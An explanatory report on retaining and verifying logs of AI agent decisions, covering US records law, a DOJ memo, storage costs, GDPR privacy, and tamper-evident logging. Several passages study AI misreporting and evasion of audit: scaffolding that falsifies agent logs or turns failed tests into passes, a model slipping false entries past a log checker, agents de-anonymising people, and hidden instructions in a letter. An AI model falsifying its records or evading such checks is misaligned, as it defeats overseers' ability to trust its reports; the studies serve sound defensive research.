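The Federal Records Act requires United States federal agencies to "make and preserve" adequate documentation of their decisions and procedures. On 21 August 2026, the National Archives explained how this duty applies to AI, in *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*.

The National Archives takes a fairly narrow view of which AI interactions are federal records. Using an AI system does not by itself create one. A prompt is likely to be a record if the agency has saved it in its own system and somebody has circulated it or used it for official business. Text that is only on the servers of ChatGPT or Claude does not necessarily count. Some AI products let users switch their own audit trail on or off, and the National Archives treats a trail that an employee keeps only as a personal reminder as a personal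 file.

This makes the status of a prompt depend partly on whether the agency chose to save it. The guidance limits that choice, because material can be "appropriate for preservation" even if no existing policy covers it. It also matters whether the agency relied on the material in a decision, so an official who used an AI summary to refuse a grant would have trouble arguing that the summary was a personal note.

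Even when a log counts as a record, a federal agency may not have to keep it for long. Agencies can destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. An AI's first draft of a refusal letter seems to fit that description, so a federal agency could probably discard it lawfully. California now requires its police to keep drafts of this kind.

Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, object that agencies that don't create records of their AI use effectively shield their decisions from oversight. State law can be broader. The UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* advises North Carolina officials that retention requirements apply to both prompts and AI output, and that officials generally can't destroy a public record unless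 an official schedule allows it.

### The Justice Department memo

On 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche gave companies a reason to keep logs but did not require them to. In a memo, he told federal prosecutors to evaluate whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people did with an AI system and what the system did. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, reports that the human side of this account includes instructions, decisions, warnings and actions.

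The memo gives zero data retention as an example of a choice prosecutors should examine. They are to ask whether it was reasonable given the risks of that use of AI, and whether the company kept other evidence. They are also to ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation began. For the nursing insurer, that would include getting records from the firm that runs the calculator.

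The memo states that it "creates no new legal obligations" and does not require any particular "recordkeeping procedure" (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). It still matters because prosecutors have discretion over whether to bring charges, and they consider a company's compliance programme when they decide. A company with a good programme may get credit even if the programme failed to prevent the misconduct, but a company that can't show what its agent did will find it harder to prove that its programme worked.

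An insurer that used zero data retention but kept full logs of its own could easily answer the prosecutors' questions. One that kept no logs might have a reasonable excuse if the AI only polished the wording of advertisements, but it would struggle to justify that choice for an agent that can deny medical care.

The memo guides prosecutors and gives private parties no rights, so it doesn't help a policyholder in an ordinary civil suit. But one footnote cites the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue those who defraud it, so the questions could also come up in a civil case against an insurer paid with federal money.

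For records, the guidance provides only a little of the "predictability" that Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward said it should provide (Department of Justice, 2026). A company knows the question but has to work out which fields a reliable account requires, and it may not learn whether its answer was good enough until it is under investigation. The department's AI task force may also revise the guidance.

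### Arguments over a general duty

Opponents of a broader mandate argue that legislators don't know enough to specify what a company should log, and the EU's delay supports their argument. If a law requires companies to log "events" before anyone has defined them, companies may store everything or only what is cheapest to store. But clearer drafting could solve part of this problem. SB 524 needed no technical standard because police officers, lawyers and software engineers can all recognise "the first draft". A law on insurance claims could just as easily specify the text the model received and the values it sent to its tools.

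Another objection is that the law doesn't require people to record their thoughts. An adjuster who worked out the remaining hours in her head would break no logging rule, so it may seem odd to require a log when a machine does the same work. The National Archives makes a similar comparison when it treats unused AI research like an employee's rough notes. The comparison is fair for research that nobody relied on, which a mandate could exempt, but it is weaker when the output led to the decision. A lawyer can question the adjuster under oath, and she may remember the claim or at least explain her usual practice. A model can't testify about 2 March, and running it again may give a different answer.

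Many companies probably share Axon's concern about "disclosure headaches." A stored draft is one more thing to search, hand over and explain, and it may contain an embarrassing mistake that somebody corrected before it did any harm. But the draft can also protect the person who corrected it. If an officer were accused of inventing the movement towards the waistband, a draft that already included it would help the officer. A duty to keep logs that applied to every insurer would also remove the advantage that the second insurer gained by recording nothing.

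Storage costs and the privacy of the people in the logs are also serious objections, but they are more about how much to keep, and for how long, than about whether to keep anything.

People may also avoid the systems that log them. A claims manager who dislikes a logged AI tool can paste a hospital letter into a personal chatbot account instead. Since 2021, US regulators have fined financial firms more than $2 billion because employees discussed business on WhatsApp and other unofficial channels, where the firms weren't keeping the messages. Few people would conclude that brokers should stop keeping records, but a logging law would need somebody to check for unofficial use.

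A mandate could also produce logs that pass inspection but don't help an investigator. For example, six months of timestamps might comply with the loosest reading of Article 12 without explaining the nursing denial. Regulators could guard against this by having an examiner pick a handful of decisions at random and ask the insurer to reconstruct each one from its records, as Ren and colleagues proposed for trading agents. An insurer that failed on a routine claim would learn what its logs lacked before anyone needed them in court.

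## What does keeping logs cost, in money and in privacy?

Storing the text of a million long agent runs costs at most a few hundred dollars a month. Paying lawyers to read that text could cost millions, and so could a data breach. Logs contain hospital letters, private questions and details of how employees spend their time, so the people in them may have good reasons to want them deleted.

### The price of storage

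An agent usually resends its whole transcript to the model at every step. If each of $N$ steps adds $d$ tokens and the software saves the full input each time, it stores $d$ tokens for the first step, $2d$ for the second, and so on:

$$d + 2d + \dots + Nd = \frac{dN(N+1)}{2}$$

Software that saves only what each step added stores $dN$ tokens. A run of 50 steps that each add 2,000 tokens then takes up 100,000 tokens instead of 2.55 million, or about 0.4 MB instead of 10.2 MB at four bytes a token. Saving the full context at every step takes $(N+1)/2$ times as much space. The nursing claim had only three model calls, so the choice hardly matters there because saving everything would only double the storage.

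A million of the 50-step runs would take up 10.2 TB if the insurer saved every full input, or 0.4 TB if it saved only the additions. In September 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS) charged $0.023 per gigabyte a month for standard storage in northern Virginia. At that price, storing the full inputs would cost about $218 a month and storing the additions about $8.60. The cheapest AWS archive, at $0.00099 per gigabyte a month, would hold the full inputs for about $9.40 a month.

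Splitting a log into many small files can cost more than storing the text. According to AWS's *Amazon S3*, customers are billed for an extra 40 KB for each item in that archive. If the insurer archived each of the 50 million steps as a separate file, it would pay about $10 a month for this overhead and 37 cents for the text. Moving the files into the archive would cost another $2,500, compared with $50 if each run were a single file.

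Storage is also getting more expensive. *Storadera Updates S3 Pricing* (Kannisto, 2026) announced that the European storage company Storadera would raise its price from €7 to €7.95 per terabyte a month, because large hard drives had more than tripled in price within a year. Even so, storing the full inputs there would cost only about €81 a month.

Saving only the additions loses no evidence as long as the agent's software never removes text. If it cuts or summarises earlier steps to make room, the log has to record each change, or an investigator can't rebuild what the model received.

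### How long the US government keeps its own logs

Companies looking for a benchmark have often used M-21-31, a 2021 rule from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It told federal agencies to keep cybersecurity logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in cold storage, which is cheaper but slower to search. OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) rescinded that rule on 22 May 2026 and requires agencies to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year.

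OMB concluded that keeping "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility" had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reported that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the old rule's August 2023 deadline. In *From M-21-31 to M-26-14*, Elastic, which sells software for searching logs, also blames inconsistent formats and tools that couldn't share data.

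At AWS prices, keeping logs of its million runs would have cost the insurer about $2,800 under the old retention periods and would cost about $1,400 under the new ones. Those figures are probably too low, because OMB counts a log as searchable only if staff can use it immediately, and a system that can search terabytes that quickly costs more than plain storage. Federal network logs are also much larger than the insurer's.

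The new minimum is less firm than it looks, because OMB's rating scale requires six months of searchable logs only for the top level. Agencies have to reach only the level below, which requires three months, within 320 days of the release of detailed technical guidance. According to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, released that guidance in August 2026 and encouraged operators of critical infrastructure to use it too.

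Under a separate records schedule, reproduced in the Department of Energy's *GRS 3.2* (2025), agencies are to destroy cybersecurity logs when they are 30 months old. OMB's minimums don't override such schedules, according to its memo. Unless the National Archives has since changed the schedule, agencies may still have to keep logs for 30 months that OMB requires them to keep for only 12.

These rules are meant to catch intruders, so none of them requires keeping prompts or model outputs. Keeping logs for a year would still have been long enough for the nursing policyholder, whose lawyer wrote seven weeks after the agent's run.

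### Retrieval, review and breaches

Retrieving logs from an archive is fairly cheap. Restoring all 10.2 TB from the cheapest AWS archive would cost about $290 in retrieval and request fees, plus $218 to keep a usable copy for a month. Standard retrieval usually finishes within 12 hours.

Legal review costs far more than storage. At the rate the New York Times estimated for its ChatExplorer logs, one minute of a lawyer's time costs $12.50, enough to store the full inputs of one 50-step run for more than 4,700 years. Such a run contains roughly 75,000 words of new text. A lawyer reading 250 words a minute would need five hours to read it and would charge $3,750.

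The insurer would search the million runs first, or use an AI model to pick out the relevant ones, rather than read them all that way. The cost of AI review is harder to predict, though. ComplexDiscovery's *A Complete Analysis of the Winter 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (2026) found that prices for traditional document review had settled, while suppliers of AI-assisted review were still working out how to charge. The survey was small, with 53 responses.

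Redaction adds to the bill, and a company may have to do it twice, as OpenAI did in the ChatGPT case.

A breach could cost as much as reviewing every run. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the global average cost at $4.99 million, up 12% in a year. Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, reports that the US average was $11.5 million and that IBM surveyed 602 organisations that had suffered an incident.

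| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Storing a million runs for a year, additions only | $100 |
| Storing a million runs for a year, full inputs | $2,600 |
| Restoring the full inputs from the archive for a month | $510 |
| One minute of a lawyer's time on each run | $12.5 million |
| An average US data breach | $11.5 million |

If the log store raised the insurer's yearly risk of an average US breach by one in 4,400, the added expected loss would equal the cost of storing the full inputs for a year. The comparison is rough because the cost of a breach depends on what the thieves take. The insurer already keeps the hospital letter in its claim file, so the log gives thieves a second place to find it.

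### Who else can ask for the log

A log that helps a policyholder challenge a denial can also be used against someone else in court. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) describes a Washington Post review that found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years. In one, a teenager known as R.K.C. had sued social media companies over addiction and mental health problems. Defence lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a chat in which he asked what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. His lawyers settled with three of the companies and dropped the case against the fourth. One of his lawyers said the chats hadn't affected the outcome.

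Police also want these records. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments and law enforcement in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. Those accounts are a tiny share of its users, and police often find the conversations on a suspect's phone without asking the company, so a shorter retention period would protect only some users.

Ryan Kriger, a former Federal Trade Commission lawyer, thinks the companies are partly to blame for this. He argued in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much data. This is a fair criticism of a chatbot company that keeps years of conversations for its own purposes. It applies less well to the nursing insurer, because the policyholder may also need the log.

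### The adjuster's privacy

A log of human review also records an employee's work. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's personal messages on a work account and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania had failed to protect the engineer's privacy, partly because Romanian courts hadn't checked whether the employer had told him in advance how far the monitoring would go.

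German employers with a works council need its agreement before they introduce technology that can monitor staff behaviour or performance. Since 2022, New York State has required private employers that monitor email or internet use to give new employees written notice.

These rules don't stop the insurer from recording that an adjuster approved a denial after four seconds. It would be safest, though, to tell adjusters what the software records, and to use the timings to investigate disputed decisions instead of ranking staff every week. Ranking could also make the timings worthless as evidence of review, because adjusters who know that a manager checks their average time can leave each file open for five minutes while they do something else.

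### What the GDPR says about keeping logs

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets an organisation keep data that identifies people only for as long as the data's purpose requires. This principle, called storage limitation, doesn't set a number of days. A related principle, data minimisation, limits what the organisation may collect. An insurer that logs everything and decides later what the logs are for would have trouble complying with either principle.

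Under Article 17, people can ask an organisation to erase their data in several situations, for example when it no longer needs the data. But the organisation can refuse if EU or national law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs the data to establish, exercise or defend legal claims.

Other parts of the GDPR help a person who wants the log kept. Article 15 lets the policyholder ask for a copy of their personal data, which the insurer must normally provide within a month. Article 18 lets the policyholder require the insurer to store data it no longer needs, without otherwise using it, if the policyholder needs the data for a legal claim. In the nursing case, a policyholder covered by the GDPR could have sent such a request in March, before either copy of the log expired. But few people know a log exists until they have hired a lawyer.

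Bloomberg Government notes that even the GDPR has exemptions that let companies share user data in response to legal demands. However, an American court order doesn't by itself create a legal obligation under the GDPR, which must come from EU or member state law. A European insurer sued in New York would have to rely mainly on the GDPR's provisions for legal claims and send only the data the case needs.

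### When one law says keep and another says delete

Suppose the nursing agent were a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, and the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs were already in force. On 10 April the policyholder asks the insurer to erase everything about the claim. The insurer can refuse to erase the log until 2 September, when the minimum period ends. The lawyer's letter of 20 April gives it another reason to keep the log, which lasts until the dispute ends. Without the letter, the insurer would need a new justification for keeping the log after 2 September.

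The wording of the two laws is circular. The AI Act's minimum retention period applies unless other law, particularly data protection law, says otherwise, while the GDPR makes an exception for data that must be kept by law. The most sensible reading is that the AI Act sets how long logs must be kept, while the GDPR limits how much personal detail they contain and who can see them. No court appears to have ruled on this.

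Britain's data protection regulator advises organisations not to keep personal data indefinitely "just in case". It accepts that they may keep what they need to defend a possible claim until that claim can no longer arise, but says they should delete anything that couldn't be relevant. In England, people usually have six years to sue over a broken contract, so an insurer could justify keeping the record of a denial for about that long.

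That advice is easier to follow for paper files than for AI logs. A human claims clerk might have ignored the paragraph of a hospital letter about the patient's family. But any paragraph could have influenced a language model, so an insurer could argue that every word is relevant to a possible claim. To avoid using that argument to keep every letter in full, the insurer could keep the full letter only for denials.

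The French regulator, CNIL, offers a more practical compromise. Once an organisation no longer needs data for daily work, it moves whatever it may need for a dispute into a separate archive that only a few authorised people can open. In 2021 CNIL also recommended keeping most logs of access to computer systems for six months to a year, close to the new American minimum.

### Can someone identify the people in a de-identified log?

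Removing names from logs protects people less than it used to, because language models can now combine small details and search the web for a match. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to identify pseudonymous users of the forum Hacker News with high precision, work that would take a person hours.

Researchers have also tried to identify people in interviews that Anthropic published with the names removed. An early attempt identified 6 of 24 people who had mentioned specific research projects, and Lermen and colleagues identified 9 of 33 scientists. Both groups were unusually easy to trace because scientists publish their work. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%.

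Nobody outside Anthropic had an answer key for those interviews, so Wen and Li built 822 synthetic ones based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to their own web pages. They removed the names and asked AI agents, most of which could search the web, to identify each person. The five best setups succeeded about 47% to 48% of the time. An attacker could also tell which answers to trust, because the guesses marked as highly confident by the six strongest setups with web search were right 89% to 97% of the time.

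Masking the names of places, organisations and other entities helped little. In a sample of interviews that the agents could identify before masking, 85.3% were still identified by at least one agent afterwards. Replacing real details with plausible false ones halved average accuracy, but would make a log useless as evidence. Instructing the agents to protect privacy reduced accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%, although in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the agent had already found it.

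The people in that experiment had chosen to be public, so an ordinary policyholder would be harder to find on the web. But someone who already knows the policyholder, such as a former spouse, may need only the date of the operation to identify them.

*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested a different attack, using real prompts. In this attack, a provider already has some of a person's conversations under their name and tries to recognise their anonymous ones. Software turned each conversation into a list of numbers representing its content, then looked for the closest known conversation. The attack identified at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of people who used coding agents, and for up to 10% of people in WildChat, a large collection of general chats. The coding figure comes from only about 30 people. Tools that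 rewrote the prompts to hide names and writing style made almost no difference.

For those results, the researchers let the attack wrongly match up to 10% of people who weren't in the provider's records. If the attack were run on 1,000 known WildChat users and 1,000 strangers, it would correctly identify up to 100 of the known users and might wrongly match 100 strangers, so a match would be right about half the time at best. That would be poor evidence in court but could be enough for a stalker or an advertiser.

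These findings matter legally because the GDPR covers data about anyone who can reasonably be identified. The EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that data stripped of direct identifiers isn't always personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. As identification gets easier, fewer recipients meet that condition. Before an insurer shares "anonymous" claim logs with an outside researcher, it should test whether an AI agent can identify anyone in them. It should also assume that its own copy is still personal data.

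### Separating names and destroying keys

Storing identities separately from the log can protect people's privacy. The insurer's software gives each claim a random code, writes only the code in the log, and stores the list matching codes to names in a separate database run by different staff. An investigator works with the coded log and asks for a name only when the investigation requires it. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing logs with anonymised user and session identifiers.

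This loses almost no evidence as long as the list survives and the software changes only the labels on the log. Masking the text itself can hide evidence. If the software masked every date in the nursing log, an investigator might not see that the search had returned last year's policy, or that the extra 40 hours belonged to the previous year. A rerun on the masked text would also test an input that the model never received.

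Another problem is that deleted data often survives in backups. Encryption can solve this. The insurer creates a separate key for each policyholder, encrypts that person's log entries with it, and stores all the keys in a separate system. To erase someone's data, it destroys their key, which makes every copy of the entries unreadable, including those in backups. This works only if no copy of the key survives and the encryption remains secure.

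The loss is total and permanent, so a litigation hold has to cover the keys as well as the logs. The defendants in the bribery case described earlier faced sanctions after they destroyed the keys to an accounting system. OMB's highest rating for logs requires two approvals before an agency retires them, and an insurer could reasonably require the same before it destroys a key.

Destroying keys also leaves gaps in wider investigations. If 50 policyholders whose claims involved the old policy have had their data erased, the insurer can no longer count those claims from the encrypted text. It could avoid some of these gaps by keeping technical details, such as the policy edition and software version, under a separate key. Those details may still be personal data if someone can link them to a claim, so the insurer would need a reason to keep them too.

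### Keeping some logs and not others

An insurer can reduce the amount of personal text it holds by saving full logs for only a random sample of runs. Suppose it keeps 5% and stores just the times and error codes for the rest. If a fault affects $k$ runs, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

If the software randomly picks 5% of claims and the insurer keeps only their logs, there is about a 95% chance that a fault affecting 60 claims will appear in at least one log. The sample therefore reveals most widespread faults, and because it is random, it also gives an unbiased estimate of how common they are. But each policyholder has only a 5% chance that the insurer kept the log of their claim, so sampling suits a tool that suggests wording for letters much better than one that can deny care.

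Ezell and colleagues suggest basing retention periods on the stakes of the decision, which avoids that problem. The nursing insurer could keep denials for six years and approvals for six months. If one claim in ten ends in denial, it would hold on average less than a fifth as much personal text as if it kept everything for six years.

This design deletes approvals early, but a policyholder needs them for comparison to show that the insurer approved similar claims from other people or treated one group worse than another. The insurer also has to judge in advance how much is at stake in each decision. An approval for 20 hours of care when the policyholder asked for 30 is partly a denial, and software that checks only for the word "approved" would delete it too soon.

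Another option is to delete most logs quickly and keep only those related to a problem for longer. As of 2025, Anthropic usually kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, but kept them for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Ezell and colleagues recommend a similar approach, with a default retention period that a company can extend for an investigation.

This fails when nobody notices the problem in time. A 30-day period would have been too short for the false tip to the Philadelphia police and the nursing policyholder. The insurer could make this less likely by having its software extend the period automatically after any denial, complaint or unusually quick approval, rather than waiting for a lawyer to do it.

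### Letting an outsider hold or inspect the log

An insurer may not trust the policyholder's expert with thousands of other people's claims, and the policyholder may not trust the insurer to choose which logs to show. An independent custodian can help with both problems. The insurer sends the custodian an encrypted copy of each log, and each holds part of the key, so neither can open that copy alone. When a dispute arises, the custodian checks that the request has a court order or the policyholder's consent. It then opens only the relevant logs, or runs the expert's search and returns the results. This adds privacy only if the insurer also deletes or restricts its own copy after a short period.

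Courts already use a simpler version. In the ChatGPT case, the parties agreed that only the newspapers' lawyers and expert analysts could see the de-identified conversations, and a protective order barred them from disclosing the data without permission or using it commercially. Bloomberg Government quotes Kriger as calling re-identification "a real worry" in general but hard to imagine from lawyers in that position. Such limits on access are more important given the evidence that names are easy to recover, because removing names isn't enough to protect privacy.

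A custodian is slow, though, and a patient who needs nursing care this week can't wait a month for access to the log. A search service also finds only what the expert thinks to search for. An expert who searches for claims with the wrong policy edition will find the retrieval fault, but may never discover that a letter contained hidden instructions, because nobody could read the letter.

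## How can anyone tell whether a log has been altered or is incomplete?

An outsider can detect later changes to a log if its owner had already given someone else a short code computed from the log's contents. Discovering that an event never reached the log is harder and usually requires a second record that someone else wrote.

### Who could alter a log

In the nursing example, the adjuster might want to change the time of the approval so that four seconds became two minutes. Few adjusters should have permission to do that, but a database administrator probably does, and could also delete the run or switch off logging for an hour. The provider could alter its own copy of the model calls, or report one model's name while running another. An intruder who takes over an administrator's account can do anything the administrator can, and has a reason to remove signs of the break-in. An agent with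 write access to its own records could change them too, so deployers should not give it that access.

Nian and colleagues rank log protection in four levels: none, storage that only accepts additions, entries linked by hashes, and entries with digital signatures. Only two of the approaches they surveyed had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns text of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes. Changing one character of the text changes the code completely, and a good hash function makes it impractical to find two texts with the same code. In a hash chain, the code for each entry also depends on the one before:

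$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, \text{entry}_i)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $\|$ joins two pieces of text, and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. The table shows a chain of three entries, with invented four-character codes in place of real hashes. The last column shows the correct hashes after the adjuster changes the time in entry 2 to 14:04:14.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
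| 1. 14:02:10, recommendation opened | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| 2. 14:02:14, denial approved | b21c | 08d5 |
| 3. 14:05:00, letter sent | 77e0 | e14b |

If the adjuster changes only the time, an auditor who recomputes the hash of entry 2 gets 08d5, while the log still contains b21c. If the adjuster replaces that hash as well, the stored hash of entry 3 no longer matches, because it was computed from b21c. To hide the edit, the adjuster therefore has to recompute every hash from entry 2 onwards.

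The insurer could do this easily, since it controls the whole log and a computer can calculate a million hashes in about a second. The rebuilt chain would be consistent. A digital signature wouldn't help if the insurer held the signing key, because it could sign the new version too.

To rule this out, the insurer can send its latest hash to somebody it doesn't control, such as a regulator or a timestamping service. If the outsider holds 77e0, a rebuilt chain that ends in e14b won't match, which exposes the edit. The hash doesn't reveal the text, so the outsider learns nothing about the claim. Seyedkazemi Ardebili traces linked timestamps to the cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, whose company, Surety, later printed hashes in the classified pages of the New York Times. NovaFabric's sealed runs use a signature, an outside timestamp and a tree of hashes.

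*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise argues that if the operator runs storage that only accepts additions, outsiders still have to trust the operator. The paper proposes publishing hashes on a blockchain, but accepts that a timestamping service or a public log may also work, under different assumptions about whom to trust.

An outside hash protects only the entries made before it was sent. If the insurer sends one each midnight, an administrator has until midnight to rewrite that afternoon's entries. In 1999, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described a way to protect earlier entries from an intruder. The logging machine protects each entry with a secret key, then uses a one-way function to turn that key into the next one and destroys the old key. An intruder who breaks in at noon finds only the current key and can't forge the morning's entries. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps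 the first key, so it can derive the later keys and check every entry.

### Merkle trees

A hash chain makes it awkward to prove that a single entry is in the log. To show that the policyholder's approval record leads to the published hash, the insurer would have to produce every later entry, including other people's claims.

A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, the software hashes each one to get $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. It then computes $H(a\|b)$ and $H(c\|d)$, and hashes those two results together to get the root, which the insurer publishes. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the insurer supplies the entry, $d$ and $H(a\|b)$. The policyholder's expert hashes the entry to get $c$, computes $H(c\|d)$, hashes $H(a\|b)$ together with that result, and checks that the answer matches the published root. This is called an inclusion proof, and the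 expert never sees the other three entries.

Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a billion entries,

$$\log_2(1{,}000{,}000{,}000) \approx 29.9$$

so the proof needs about 30 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is 960 bytes.

In 2009 Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach published an efficient tree structure for growing logs. It can also prove that today's log contains yesterday's unchanged. For a log of 80 million events, a proof took up only 3 KB, according to *Right to History* (2026). Certificate Transparency applied this approach to the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Anyone can inspect its logs, which now cover billions of certificates.

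Public inspection also protects against an owner who keeps two versions of a log. An insurer could send one root to its regulator and another to the policyholder, each matching a different version of the log. The regulator and the policyholder would discover this only by comparing roots.

### Events that never reached the log

Numbering the entries helps reveal deletions. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that decides which tool calls an agent may make, gives each entry a number as well as a hash, and its checker distinguishes a gap in the numbers from an altered entry. But an event that the software never logged leaves no gap, because it never got a number. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another design for agent logs, states that it guarantees the integrity of recorded events but not that every event reaches the recorder.

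Missing entries are easier to detect when someone other than the log's keeper numbers the entries. If the firm that runs the calculator numbered the insurer's requests and returned the number with each answer, a reader who saw only requests 501 and 503 in the log could tell that 502 was missing.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which a signed, hash-chained log passes every check and lists three emails sent from an agent's account. The company's mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth through a route that wasn't logged, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway's record proves that an email is missing from the log, but not which of these happened.

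Zhao also proves that nobody could have detected the omission from the log alone. Two companies could have identical logs even if one company's agent sent three emails, all with approval, and the other's sent a fourth without approval and left it out of the log. Any method that reads only the log must give the same answer for both companies, so it can't correctly certify the first without wrongly certifying the second. Signatures and hash chains can't reveal the omission either, because they cover only recorded entries.

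Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, showed this with aider, a program that uses a model to write software. They added a hash chain to the log kept by aider's scaffolding, then made the scaffolding falsify that log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed verification all 28 times because the scaffolding had computed it from the false entries.

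A log can also be incomplete when nobody has tampered with the software. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, rejects any reply in which the model requests several tools at once, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, the logs from 19 of 28 runs were missing rejected replies, although each log looked complete.

Their remedy is a second log, written by a separate process, that records everything passing between the scaffolding and the model, every program the agent starts and every file it changes. A script compares the two logs and treats anything missing from the first as an omission, and anything found only there as an invention or an edit. Using rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. It also found SWE-agent's missing replies in 15 of those 84.

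Readers did much worse without the second log. In another set of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 identified 49% of altered logs and mistook 5% of genuine ones for altered. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, identified 37% of altered logs and mistook 10% of genuine ones for altered.

The comparison also has weaknesses. When Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules and asked it to slip a false entry into the log, it succeeded all 35 times it copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log. They fixed this with a one-line change. The experiments also covered only coding tasks of up to seven minutes, which produce tidier records than an insurer's claims department would.

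Where the second log is recorded also matters. Dai and colleagues tested scaffolding that changed a failed test into a pass before the model saw the result. The record of the model's traffic then contained the same false result as the agent's log, and only the record of the test program itself showed that the test had failed. Similarly, if the insurer's scaffolding swapped one policy edition for another before the third model call, the provider's copy would match the insurer's log. An investigator would need the policy database's own record of what it returned.

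Whoever runs the second log could rewrite it too. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, the model provider had stored its own copies of all 708 calls, and they matched the second log exactly. A deployer with zero data retention cannot make this comparison, but a provider could offer a substitute by keeping a hash of each call without the text.

Even simple counts from two parties can test a claim. Suppose the insurer says that an adjuster opened the file before every denial in March. The firm that prints its letters counted 412 denials, but the claims software recorded adjusters opening only 409 of the files. If the software's records for March are complete, three denials went out without review and the insurer's statement is false. If a server failure destroyed some records, no one can tell from these counts whether the other three files were opened. Zhao recommends specifying the policy, the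 period, the records, who writes them and the decision rule before anyone looks at the evidence, so that the insurer can't redefine "review" after seeing the count.

Zhao also advises limiting the second record to the fields this test needs. The printing firm can count letters without keeping copies of them.

### Write-once storage

Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file until a set date. On Amazon's cloud, even the account's owner cannot remove a lock in "compliance" mode, but people with a special permission can remove one in "governance" mode. A policyholder's expert should ask which mode the insurer used. For decades, US broker-dealers had to keep electronic records in write-once form, but since 2023 the SEC has also accepted systems that record every change.

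A lock preserves the original text, while a hash can only reveal that it changed. A lock doesn't prevent anyone from storing a false entry, so the insurer should lock each entry within seconds, before an administrator has time to edit it. A locked file can also conflict with a person's right to erasure. The design in *aiAuthZ* avoids this conflict by computing each hash from a digest of the text instead of the text itself. The operator can then make the text unreadable while the chain still passes verification and shows what the system decided.

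### Did the named model produce the output?

A provider could save money by running a smaller or compressed model under the name of a better one, and the log would then contain the wrong model name even though nobody had edited it. Rerunning the named model and comparing outputs word for word is a poor test, because the same model can produce different outputs each time.

TOPLOC, published in 2025 by Jack Min Ong and colleagues at the company Prime Intellect, compares values computed inside the model. For every 32 tokens, the provider saves a 258-byte fingerprint of the largest values in the model's final layer. A checker with the same weights later runs the finished text through the model and compares the values, allowing for small rounding differences. In the researchers' tests, this caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

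One version of DiFR, also from 2025, needs no fingerprint. Adam Karvonen and colleagues rerun the model with the same seed and measure how far each recorded token is from the one the true model would have chosen. With 300 tokens of output, this method distinguished a model compressed to four bits from the full one with an AUC above 0.999. This means the compressed run would look more suspicious in more than 999 of 1,000 random pairings with an honest run. A second version uses fingerprints and needs only two tokens.

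These error rates come from substitutions the researchers chose, so they may not hold for a provider that makes subtler changes to avoid detection. Both tests also require the model's weights, so an insurer that rents a closed model can't run them itself and would have to persuade the provider to let an independent auditor do it. A match also doesn't prove that the log is complete, because an insurer could generate twenty recommendations and log only the one it preferred, which would still pass.

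### How US courts accept machine records

A party that wants to use a log in a US federal court first has to authenticate it, which means showing that it is what the party says it is. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to reach that conclusion. One way to authenticate a log, under Rule 901(b)(9), is to describe the system that made it and show that the system "produces an accurate result". For example, the insurer's engineer could testify about how the software logs each tool call.

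Since December 2017, a written certificate has often been enough to authenticate electronic evidence under the US Federal Rules of Evidence. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic system, and Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. In both cases a qualified person signs the certificate, and the other side gets notice and a chance to object. For a copy, the certificate usually states that the copy's hash matches the hash of the original.

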